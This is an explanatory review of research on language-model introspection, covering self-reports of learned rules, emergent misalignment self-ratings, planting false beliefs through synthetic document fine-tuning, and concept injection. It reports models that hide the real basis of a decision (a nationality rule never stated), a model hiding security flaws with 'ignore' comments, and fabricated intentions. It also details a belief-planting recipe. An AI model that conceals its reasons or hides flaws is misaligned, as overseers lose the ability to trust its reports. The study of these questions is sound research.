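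After about 150 training steps, the model had learned the rule. It followed the rule on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications but never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its responses, barely more than the 42.8% before training, and usually only when restating the application. The researchers showed it two applications from a 65-year-old man who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model dismissed the shortfall as minor when the man was Canadian but treated it as a serious risk when he was American.

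The model's earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality, which is an improper reason for refusing a loan. But the model also mentioned most of the more acceptable criteria the researchers tried, such as age and education, fairly rarely. The exception was whether the applicant had money left after expenses, which the model had discussed often even before the researchers trained it.

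The stated reasons did affect the recommendations. The researchers kept the model's reasoning, changed the nationality in the application and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. One commenter argued that the model had probably decided as soon as it saw the nationality, written an excuse, and then used the excuse as a convenient reminder of its decision. With more training, it might learn to ignore the excuse. At the commenter's suggestion, one of the researchers let the model add to its reasoning before answering, and the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%. In one case, the model added a sentence that reversed its argument.

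Another commenter thought it unsurprising that models don't say what they learn, because they usually don't know. Someone who co-wrote *Tell Me About Yourself* replied with that paper's results. The commenter admitted overstating the case, but suggested why the results differed. A model probably has an internal representation of insecure code before fine-tuning and can already put it into words, so training only has to activate it. The model probably has no equally simple representation of favouring Canadians.

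The steering vectors that Wang and colleagues found fit this explanation well. The random weights are harder to explain this way, because the models are unlikely to have already had a representation of Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings. The loan study is weaker evidence of missed learning than its title suggests, because its researchers looked for the rule in the model's reasoning and did not ask the model what it had learned.

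Agarwal (2026) asked more directly in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, after training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. Some versions learned by imitating recipes with substitutes, and others by being rewarded for leaving the ingredients out. The table compares the original model with averages over three training runs of each kind.

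| | Before training | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of ingredients it would use that omit all five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients it names as ones it avoids, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names at least one when told it has been trained to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% |
| Says a chef would use at least one | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The third row includes a measure of false reports. The original model had no such training and seldom avoided the ingredients, but when told otherwise, it named at least one of them 65% of the time. Garlic and butter are easy guesses. The trained models did avoid the ingredients, but named one 19% of the time. Treating these figures as the rates of false and correct reports gives a d′ of about −1.3, so on this question, naming a banned ingredient was evidence that a model had not learned the rule.

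But the model may have failed because reporting the rule requires writing "garlic", a word its training had taught it not to write. The last row suggests that it avoided the word even when describing what someone else would cook. A model can report a taste for risk without using a word it was trained to avoid. Agarwal also added 20 examples to the imitation training, in each of which the model answered questions about itself by naming all five ingredients, but they did not restore its ability to report them.

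### Reports that appear after the skill

A model's reports can improve as training continues. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau repeated the experiment with random weights on several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. At step 1,000 of training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the implanted preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. None of the training examples had asked for a report.

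Anyone who tested the model at step 1,000 would have concluded that it could not describe what it had learned. Smaller versions with 4 and 8 billion weights learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers could not explain. However, a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion weights learned to report accurately without the delay, and the large Qwen3 model avoided most of the early drop in accuracy when it could reason before answering.

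The researchers looked for the cause by removing parts of the adapter. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the later version of the model seemed to store its preferences five or six layers earlier than the version from step 1,000. They suspected that this allowed the parts of the model that turn information into words to use the preferences. To test this, they took a version with 14 billion weights and 40 layers, which normally reported badly, and trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate. Martha's new links for colour had a similar problem, because they formed where her language could not access them.

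Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether accurate reports used the same parts of the model as the choices. They made 32 pairs of models by training a small adapter on one new character at a time. In each pair, one model started from the version at step 1,000 and the other from the later version. Both made good choices, but only the second reported them accurately.

For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the extra adapter contributed to the choices and how much it contributed to the reports. They compared the two patterns using a score where 1 means an exact match and 0 means no relation. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. To check that these parts affected the answers, the researchers switched on only those that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed only one-eighth to one-twelfth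 as many parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

An inspector could use this method without reading the report. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so an inspector cannot use it to tell whether a particular model is reliable. All the accurate reporters also started from a model with more training, which may account for some of the difference. The researchers note that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", giving true reports that do not come from the process they describe.

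### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Reports of this kind could be useful if training accidentally made a model dangerous. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' self-ratings would follow this change and then its reversal. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, and then on correct answers or secure code.

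At each stage, the researchers gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies and scored the worst of ten replies to each. They also asked the models to rate themselves, for example as harmless or harmful and as honest or dishonest. In a less direct test, they told the model to answer an unrelated question in one language if the model was harmless and in another if it was harmful.

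On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-rating for misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the bad examples, then fell to 0.19 after the good ones. Across 15 models, self-rated harm correlated with measured harmfulness at 0.79. The models were not asked whether they had changed, so a developer would have to compare ratings from different stages to notice a change.

A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought some of the smaller models much safer than they were. After training on correct trivia answers, the harmfulness of the full-sized GPT-4.1 fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The average for the two smaller models fell much less, from about 0.67 to about 0.55, but their self-ratings fell as well. Across all three sizes, the average self-rating after this training was only 0.14.

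### A self-description that comes with the training

Training might make a model risk-seeking and separately teach it the fact "I am risk-seeking". Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this *causal bypassing*, because the training produces the right report without the report depending on the behaviour. The model would go on reporting that it was risk-seeking even if it later stopped being so. They note that Betley and colleagues had already acknowledged that behaviour and report might be "two different effects of the same training data".

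The difference matters most when a model changes or meets a new situation. A stored description can become outdated, and training cannot provide one for every situation, so a report that depends on the model's current state is more likely to stay accurate.

Random weights stop the original model from guessing the answer, but the fine-tuned model might have stored a description of each character's preferences as it learned to choose. New conversations do not rule this out either. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes this point about Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, while crediting its strong controls against guessing. Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge this possibility.

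Reversing the behaviour does not rule it out either, because the correct trivia answers could have given Vaugrante and colleagues' models a new, harmless self-description. Results from the smaller models suggest that this can happen, since their self-ratings improved much more than their behaviour did.

The delay Atkinson and colleagues found rules out only the simplest version of the explanation, in which the model always learns an accurate description at the same time as the behaviour. The model could still have stored a description later. Their comparison of the parts of the model used for choices and reports is stronger evidence against a separate description, because choices and reports would be less likely to use the same parts if the model relied on one.

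But a shared part does not prove that the model inspects itself. The steering vector for risk could push the model towards gambles when it chooses and towards the word "risk" when someone asks about its preferences. Removing the vector would remove both effects, even if the model had never examined how it makes choices. This explanation works less well for random weights, because no single word expresses all five of Macbeth's preferences. The model might still use one set of stored weights both to choose and to answer questions. If so, its reports would change with those weights and would be useful even to researchers who would not call the process introspection.

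Morris and Plunkett argue that to exclude causal bypassing, researchers need a change that could lead to a correct report only through the state being reported. They thought that only Lindsey's experiments with altered activations met this condition. Adding a vector for "all caps" gives a model no obvious reason to say that someone has altered its activations, unless it detects the alteration. Naming the concept is much weaker evidence, because the vector could directly make the model talk about capital letters.

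A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post objected that even the "yes" might have another cause. The commenter compared the model to a playwright who has bet $1,000 on working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. In one scene, a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The playwright can have the patient say yes and describe an aardvark, regardless of what the patient feels. A vector for a concept might similarly make the model say yes because that answer creates an opening to mention the concept.

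Morris and Plunkett added a note to the post accepting that the experiment might not avoid the problem. Lindsey then ran a version in which the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The results were similar, even though the model could now also mention the concept after answering "no". The reader called this decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation, but still wanted more experiments.

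## Experiments that plant a fact and test whether the model believes what it says

A model can state a new fact and still not use it. To study this, researchers plant false facts, such as the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They can then check whether the model uses 450°F when it writes software for an oven, and whether it defends the figure when someone objects.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, loosely define believing a fact as behaving consistently with it "in a wide range of contexts". Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed this into a measure of *belief depth*. A model holds a fact deeply if it uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it under scrutiny and argument, and represents it internally as it does facts learned in its original training. The team planted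 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three ways of planting them.

### Three ways to plant a fact

The simplest way to plant a fact is to state it in the *system prompt*, text that a model receives before the conversation starts. This doesn't change the model's weights. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 prompts for each fact, making them as convincing as it could, and the researchers used the most effective one.

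Researchers can also edit the weights directly. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, a method for changing facts that link a subject to an object, such as France to its capital, Paris. AlphaEdit first searches for a layer that holds the link. It treats a table of weights W in that layer as a store that turns a key k, the activations for "France", into a value that leads to "Paris". It then looks for a change Δ such that

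(W + Δ)k = v and ΔK₀ = 0,

where v is a value that leads to a different city, such as Rome, and K₀ is a set of keys from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The second condition protects the model's other knowledge.

Longer stories do not fit this form well. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is compact, but it does not identify the amendment. If the researchers add that context, the key depends on the exact wording of the sentence.

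Wang and colleagues used a third way, *synthetic document fine-tuning*:

1. Researchers write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, and summarise it as a list of key facts.
2. For each key fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles.
3. The model plans and writes many documents of each kind.
4. It revises them to remove errors and contradictions with the description.
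5. Researchers fine-tune the target model on the documents as if they were part of its original training text.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens (word fragments) long, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80.

### Using the fact without being asked about it

Direct questions are a poor test of whether a model believes a planted fact. Slocum and colleagues trained models on sets of 40,000 documents and varied the number of different instructions used to generate each set. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the same description. Models trained on paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse when they had to apply the fact elsewhere.

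The researchers tested this wider use with three kinds of task that never mention the planted fact. For the cake fact, they asked the model to program a smart oven, explain temperature safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the planted fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

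Models generally used the planted facts if they had read them in a prompt or learned them from synthetic documents, though less often when the facts were highly absurd. Models edited directly with AlphaEdit mostly did not use them. One planted fact was that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, the model trained on documents recommended the courses and cited the invented 2018 study behind the claim. The directly edited model gave general arguments for both sides and did not mention the planted fact.

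These tests could not distinguish the prompted models from the fine-tuned ones, because both used the fact in their work. The two kinds of model responded differently when the researchers challenged them.

### Asking the model to reconsider

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues planted in models the false claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%. They then warned the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, told them to answer according to what they actually believed, and asked about the vote. The model trained on documents answered that the amendment had passed. The prompted model and the directly edited model both answered that voters had defeated it, and the edited model added, "I'm not bound by any finetuning".

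In another test, each model answered the question, and the researchers then showed it its own answer, told it that another model had written it, and asked it to find the false belief. The prompted model first said that the amendment had passed, then corrected this and added, accurately, that 59% of voters had rejected it. The model trained on documents found fault only with a detail about an abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. It also defended this claim through several rounds of argument with a second model.

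The prompted model clearly repeated a fact without believing it. The true result was still in its weights, and it only had to be asked to look for errors to state it. If the model said, "I have learned that the amendment passed", that would be true only of the text in its context window.

Letting fine-tuned models reason for longer made little difference. The researchers tested Qwen3 32B on six facts, having it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and telling it to look for contradictions. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that developers may not have trained current models to question their own beliefs.

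Evidence was more effective than argument at getting fine-tuned models to give up the planted facts. They often did so when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts. But a search that returned the false account persuaded the original model about as easily. The result therefore shows how much models trust search results, and is weak evidence of how firmly the fine-tuned models held the planted facts.

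### Reading signs of truth from activations

A model might defend a claim while its activations still mark the claim as false. To check for this, researchers use a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones from the model's activations alone. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 statements about real things, such as companies and plants, then applied it to the planted facts. They counted a success only when the probe classified the planted claim as true and the original fact as false.

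Models given the facts through prompting or synthetic documents usually passed this test, except with the most absurd facts. But the prompted models had abandoned the same facts under pressure, which is a reason to distrust the probe as a test of how deeply a model holds a belief. The probe may detect what a model is treating as true at that moment. When the researchers repeated the test with the warning about false fine-tuning, the readings fell further for prompted models than for those trained on documents.

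They then made the test harder by training probes to find planted falsehoods. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and also tested 20 facts they had not planted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and used it to classify statements about the remaining one. The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but they missed all the invented events dated after the model's *knowledge cutoff* (the point where its original training text ends) and three of the five dated before it.

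A probe that flagged a planted fact may have been detecting the style of the synthetic documents rather than the model's disbelief. Those documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and the probes appear to have relied partly on how normal something seemed.

### Which facts resisted

Slocum and colleagues divided the 24 facts into four groups:

| Group | Number | Example of a planted claim | Result of training on documents |
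|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect | Passed even the harder probe test |
| Earlier events | 5 | The Kansas amendment passed | Withstood challenges; three of five passed the harder probe test |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly withstood challenges; failed the harder probe test |
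| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under scrutiny |

The first group is weak evidence of learning, although it looks like the greatest success. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so the false versions often seemed more likely to a model with no information about either. The original model therefore often agreed with the planted claim before any training. This is the same problem as a false report from an unchanged copy.

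Across all 24 facts, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer was the best predictor of how well a fact was planted, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. Planted facts usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the absurd ones needed more. One absurd claim was that programmers reviewing code routinely skip any section marked "ignore below". The model's answers to open questions agreed with this claim 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% of the time after equally long training on 2,000 repeated documents.

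Warning labels had surprisingly little effect. The researchers put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, the models could recognize that such documents were untrustworthy. But after training on them, the models believed the more plausible facts about as strongly as they did without the notices. The notices weakened belief only in the absurd facts. Someone who read the documents might reasonably predict that the model would reject their claims, so training data can be a misleading guide to what a model has learned.

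### One planted fact through the tests

The claim about gravity produced the most revealing failure. Newton's law says that the attraction between two masses falls with the square of the distance between them,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

and the planted version replaces r² with r³. At twice the distance, gravity would be one-eighth as strong instead of one-quarter.

The change would also affect much of what a model already knows. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Under Newton's law, its year should last about 5.2^1.5 = 11.9 Earth years, which is correct. Under the planted law, it would last 5.2² = 27. A model that fully believed the planted law would have to revise its belief about the length of Jupiter's year or explain why the year is shorter than the law predicts.

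Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presupposed the inverse cube law. The model then used that law to solve a physics problem. But when they showed it descriptions of the inverse cube and inverse square laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse square law. Slocum and colleagues found the same inconsistency in Llama. The planted law affected its physics answers and its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars, but when they asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

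Suppose this model reported, "I have learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law." In ordinary English, nobody can learn that something is true if it is false, so we can read the report as a claim that the model now believes the law. The report is accurate about how the model solves physics problems but false about what it treats as true across many uses, because the model rejects the law when it considers it directly. A more accurate report would be, "I now use an inverse cube law in calculations, but I judge it false when I compare it with the inverse square law."

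The model could not give that report by checking only its answers to physics problems. Checking only what it says when asked to reflect would not be enough either, because it might deny a change that still affects its calculations. With the claim about skipped code, Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what a model did and what it said. When told to hide security flaws in programs, Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes used "ignore" comments to do so, but it almost always judged the claim false when it compared the two versions. Putting the claim in the prompt had the same effect on its code, so acting on a claim is weak evidence of believing it.

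### Believing a fact without knowing that it is new

A model can also hold a planted fact deeply yet be unable to report having learned it. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked what that information might be. Models trained only on synthetic documents sometimes named the right topic. One that had learned a false account of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug as an area where mistakes might occur.

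Training seems to have made the models more likely to mention the planted topic in anything they wrote, including their guesses about their own training. This would explain their answers more simply than the idea that they were reporting what they had learned. The models named the topic about as often when the researchers said that the information was true. They also brought it up where it did not belong. When asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, for example, a model might mention Relyvrio.

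The researchers could remove this effect by mixing in ordinary web pages and starting every synthetic document with the same marker, which taught the model to bring up the topic mainly after seeing the marker. The models then almost completely lost the ability to name what they had learned but believed it about as strongly as before, so this is a case of missed learning.

Asking models whether they had any surprising beliefs worked better. They often revealed the planted fact, probably because the documents had described it as surprising. A second model could also help them find it over four turns of conversation. In both cases, models might identify the fact from how unusual it seems, without any record of when they learned it.

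The harder probe test suggests why this is difficult. The researchers repeated it without any planted true facts in the training set, so the probes could use signs of recent synthetic training as well as signs of falsehood. The probes still missed all the invented events dated after the knowledge cutoff and some dated before it. A learning detector that relied on the same kind of sign would also miss those facts, although the model had learned them especially well.

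Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original is more promising. The researchers ran both versions of Qwen3 1.7B on unrelated web pages and subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's. The difference contained clear traces of the planted topic, at least when they had trained the model on synthetic documents alone.

Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses the method on a widely deployed model should tell the model they have done so, even if they don't name the facts. The model could then truthfully say that its developers had changed some of its beliefs, but it would know this only because someone had told it.

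### How far a planted belief spreads

Later experiments support the finding that a planted fact can affect some of a model's beliefs and not others. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to test whether planting a claim, such as the discovery of a new planet in 2025, also changes related beliefs, such as whether astronomy textbooks will need updating. In a model with 3 billion weights, related beliefs changed as expected, but so did unrelated beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion weights kept unrelated beliefs more stable but did not always update the related ones. A model that reported only the planted fact would therefore give an incomplete account of what it had learned.

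Planted claims about values also affect a model's answers unevenly. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* describes using Slocum and colleagues' method to convince a model that AIs are moral persons. The model accepted the claim readily, but its answers about the moral importance of AIs changed a great deal in some contexts and hardly at all in others.

Work in 2026 has taken the method beyond isolated facts. *Social Priors* (2026) applies it to what models believe about the people who use them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing their developer's rules for how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the rules in the documents. A planted belief can therefore change what a model learns from later training, and testing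 the model straight after planting the belief would not reveal this. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) examines whether researchers can transfer a planted belief from one stage of a model's training to another by adding the change in weights that produced it.

### Whether "belief" is the right word

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes Murray Shanahan and colleagues' argument that a chatbot's behaviour is best understood as role-play. An actor playing a doctor may give consistent medical advice without believing it. David Chalmers distinguishes a model that merely plays a role from one that has made the role real. The 2026 paper tries to measure that difference by comparing claims that people in a past era believed with claims that were false in that era.

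Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against the view that their models were only pretending to believe the planted facts. They told an unmodified model to pretend that a planted fact was true. It passed simple tests but did badly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. It also tended to drop the pretence when a wrong answer would cause real harm, whereas the fine-tuned models usually kept to all but the most absurd facts. In another experiment, they trained a model on conversations in which it was told that the fact was false and that it must pretend otherwise. Without those instructions, the model no longer stated the fact. These results show that pretending and believing lead to different behaviour, though they are also consistent with the view that a chatbot's normal character is itself a role.

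A second objection is that the word "belief" is too definite. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post that repeats some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, argues that language models lack "crisp beliefs" and instead have a collection of belief-like tendencies. On this view, the main problem is choosing tests that measure the tendencies people care about. The gravity results support this, since the best answer to whether the model *really* believes the inverse cube law may be a list of what it does in each situation.

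The usual reply is that consistent use across tasks is enough. Dennett defended this kind of view in *The Intentional Stance*, which Slocum and colleagues cite as an influence. He held that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it reliably helps predict what it will do. This view suits reports of learning well, because someone who hears a model report that it has learned a new baking temperature wants to know what temperature its recipes will give and whether it will abandon the claim when questioned. The tests can check both without settling whether the model has an inner life.

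The reply is only as strong as the tests. Slocum and colleagues developed their method on Llama 3.3 70B, which gave the strongest results, and some other models scored about 20 points lower on the more demanding questions. Wang and colleagues warn that more advanced models might find ways to recover their true beliefs. They suggest a stricter standard, under which a model could not tell planted falsehoods from its real knowledge even after researchers trained it to do so. The harder probe test comes close to this standard, and most of the planted facts failed it.

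## Experiments that alter a model's internal state and ask whether it noticed

Researchers can alter a model's activations while it answers a question, without changing its weights. This avoids teaching the model a description of itself along with a new behaviour. The text does not indicate whether a trial includes an alteration. The alteration is not learning, but it tests whether the model can detect an internal change, an ability that Martha's learning detector depends on.

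### How a concept injection trial works

Lindsey calls the method *concept injection*. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference, v, stands for bread. Adding it at one layer changes the activations there from h to

h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A trial then has four steps:

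1. The researcher explains the method to the model and says that half of the trials will include an injected "thought". The model's reply is a ready-made "Ok".
2. On an injection trial, the researcher adds the vector from the start of the trial until the model finishes answering. On a control trial, the researcher adds nothing.
3. The researcher asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
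4. Another model grades the answer. A successful answer is coherent, says yes, names the right concept, and claims the detection before mentioning the concept.

The order matters because a vector for "bread" also makes a model more likely to write about bread, and a model that noticed this in its own answer would know no more than any reader. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, said this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. The grading rules exclude such cases.

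Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, all from 2025 or earlier. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 reached its success rate of about 20% with injections about two thirds of the way through the model. None of the nine models made a false claim in 100 control trials. That is a good result, but a model that makes false claims 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 100 trials.

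Most injections went unreported. Weak ones usually had no effect on the answer, and very strong ones overwhelmed the model. For example, with a strong vector for "dust", it described seeing a speck of dust. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It did much worse with random vectors, detecting only 9 in 100 even at a higher strength.

Explaining the method beforehand also made a large difference. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual without this explanation, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. A learning detector would have to do better without an explanation, because nobody tells a model in advance when it is about to learn something.

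In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had injected a vector for "bread" into the activations from before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the answer did not have this effect. The model apparently uses its earlier activations to judge what it intended, so altering them can make it misreport its intentions.

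### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models. Its figures are averages over several injection strengths and include only coherent answers.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to detect an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
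| Also names the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False claims on control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Qwen guessed "apple" 3,542 times out of 4,733. It also gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked simply to name a word, so it seems to have been guessing. If the models had sensed roughly what the injected concept was, their wrong guesses should have been close to it, such as "music" for "trumpets". Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

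Lederman and Mahowald then changed parts of the procedure to see whether this would affect detecting and naming differently. They replaced the model's "Ok" with the concept word, which then appeared in the conversation for no reason. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. When they added the vector only until Qwen began to answer, it detected injections about as often, but mentioned the concept much less if the injection was in a middle or late layer. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones appeared after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

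They conclude that the models detect only that something is unusual. The vector then keeps pushing the model towards the concept as it writes, sometimes strongly enough that the model names the concept instead of saying "apple". Martha is in a similar position when she first sees colour, except that she admits she can't name what has changed. Qwen's report that it noticed something is therefore much more trustworthy than its answer about what it noticed.

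The title's term "content-agnostic" needs qualifying, because the chance of detection depends heavily on the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never. The detection signal can depend on the vector without conveying to the model what the vector means. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that traces of information about the concept remain inside a model after the injection has stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this does not show that the part of the model that detects the injection can use those traces.

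### Other reasons for saying yes

An injection might make a model say yes to anything. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested this on the small model Llama 3.1 8B by asking it questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injections shifted the model towards "yes" on these questions by almost exactly as much as on the question about injected thoughts. The correlation was 0.999, so a "yes" from this model is not evidence that it noticed the injection.

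Larger models do better on this control. Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions in Opus 4.1, and Lederman and Mahowald found little in their two models. But Lederman and Mahowald also tried questions closer to the original. They told Qwen that on half of the trials they would give it the feeling of having hands, or that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow, and then asked whether this was happening. In one setting with strong injections, Qwen claimed to feel hands 29% of the time and said yes about the cow 16.3% of the time, though it never said yes about the cow without an injection. Both rates were below its rate for real injections in the same layers, so some detection remains after subtracting them, but much less than in the headline figures.

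The researchers also asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injection, while injecting the vector into Qwen itself. For injections in many layers, Qwen answered yes about as often as when they asked about itself. For injections in early layers, it answered yes much more often about itself, and in an earlier version of the paper the researchers took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They later found that the question about the other model had been much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, the difference mostly disappeared, and they lost confidence in their interpretation.

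### Noticing something odd is not the same as self-monitoring

Singh and colleagues accept that models can sometimes tell when researchers have injected something, but they question whether this is introspection in a strong sense. They think strong introspection requires privileged access, meaning that the input alone is not enough to predict the report. They think it also requires *second-order computation*, meaning that the report comes from a representation about another of the model's representations, such as "my normal processing was disturbed".

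They argue that privileged access is not enough for self-monitoring, because everything a language model does depends on its internal state. A model uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, but nobody thinks it is inspecting itself. A simple rule could also print "my activations were altered" whenever some activation grew too large. The rule might be right nearly every time, but it would only be reacting to a number. A report's accuracy therefore can't settle whether it came from self-monitoring.

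Concept injection gives privileged access by design, since the input is the same with and without the vector. But in Lindsey's trials, the statements "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" are always true together. Singh and colleagues separated them with a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

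When the models could answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false claims of injection on ordinary control trials. But they frequently classified the gaslight trials as injections. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer that its activations had been altered, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had also largely reproduced Lindsey's results, failed the three-option test too.

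This is strong evidence that these models' reports do not specifically track alterations of their activations. It is weaker evidence against self-monitoring in general. A model could correctly detect that it is preoccupied with sushi and still be wrong about why. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the source of a state is a separate ability. They also say that passing their test would not show that a model performs second-order computation. They could not test Claude, because outsiders cannot alter its activations.

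### Predicting a model's internal state from its input

Some experiments presented as tests of self-inspection don't even show privileged access. In one, by Li Ji-An and colleagues, models read sentences about good and bad behaviour, such as telling a baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". The researchers divided the sentences into two groups according to each model's activations, showed the model some sentences labelled by group, and asked it to label new ones. It did well, which seemed to show that it was reading its own state.

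Singh and colleagues point out that the labels may follow the meaning of the sentences. They trained a simple classifier on the representations of the words before any layer of the model had processed them. For labels based on the main pattern of variation in the activations, this classifier did at least as well as the model. For labels based on a classifier of right and wrong, they shuffled the training data so that the labels no longer followed the meaning. The model's accuracy then dropped almost to what it would get by always giving the more common answer. The drop alone does not prove that the model cannot read its activations, since an arbitrary label may also be harder to learn from a few examples, but the two controls together leave no reason to think that the model did read them.

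They found the same problem in an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which asked models to report how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The models chose from three labels for the strength of each belief. Llama 3 70B chose the right one 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome", and not the conflicting evidence, scored 50% and 55%.

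A report of learning needs the same control, because someone who reads only the lesson might be able to predict it.

### A default "no" and the parts that override it

Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, traced part of the process by which Gemma 3 27B reports whether its internal state has been altered. Late in the model, they found components they call *gates*, which push it towards answering "no" and are most active when nothing unusual has happened. Earlier layers contain hundreds of thousands of *evidence carriers*, each of which responds weakly to changes in particular directions. An injected vector activates some of these, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "yes".

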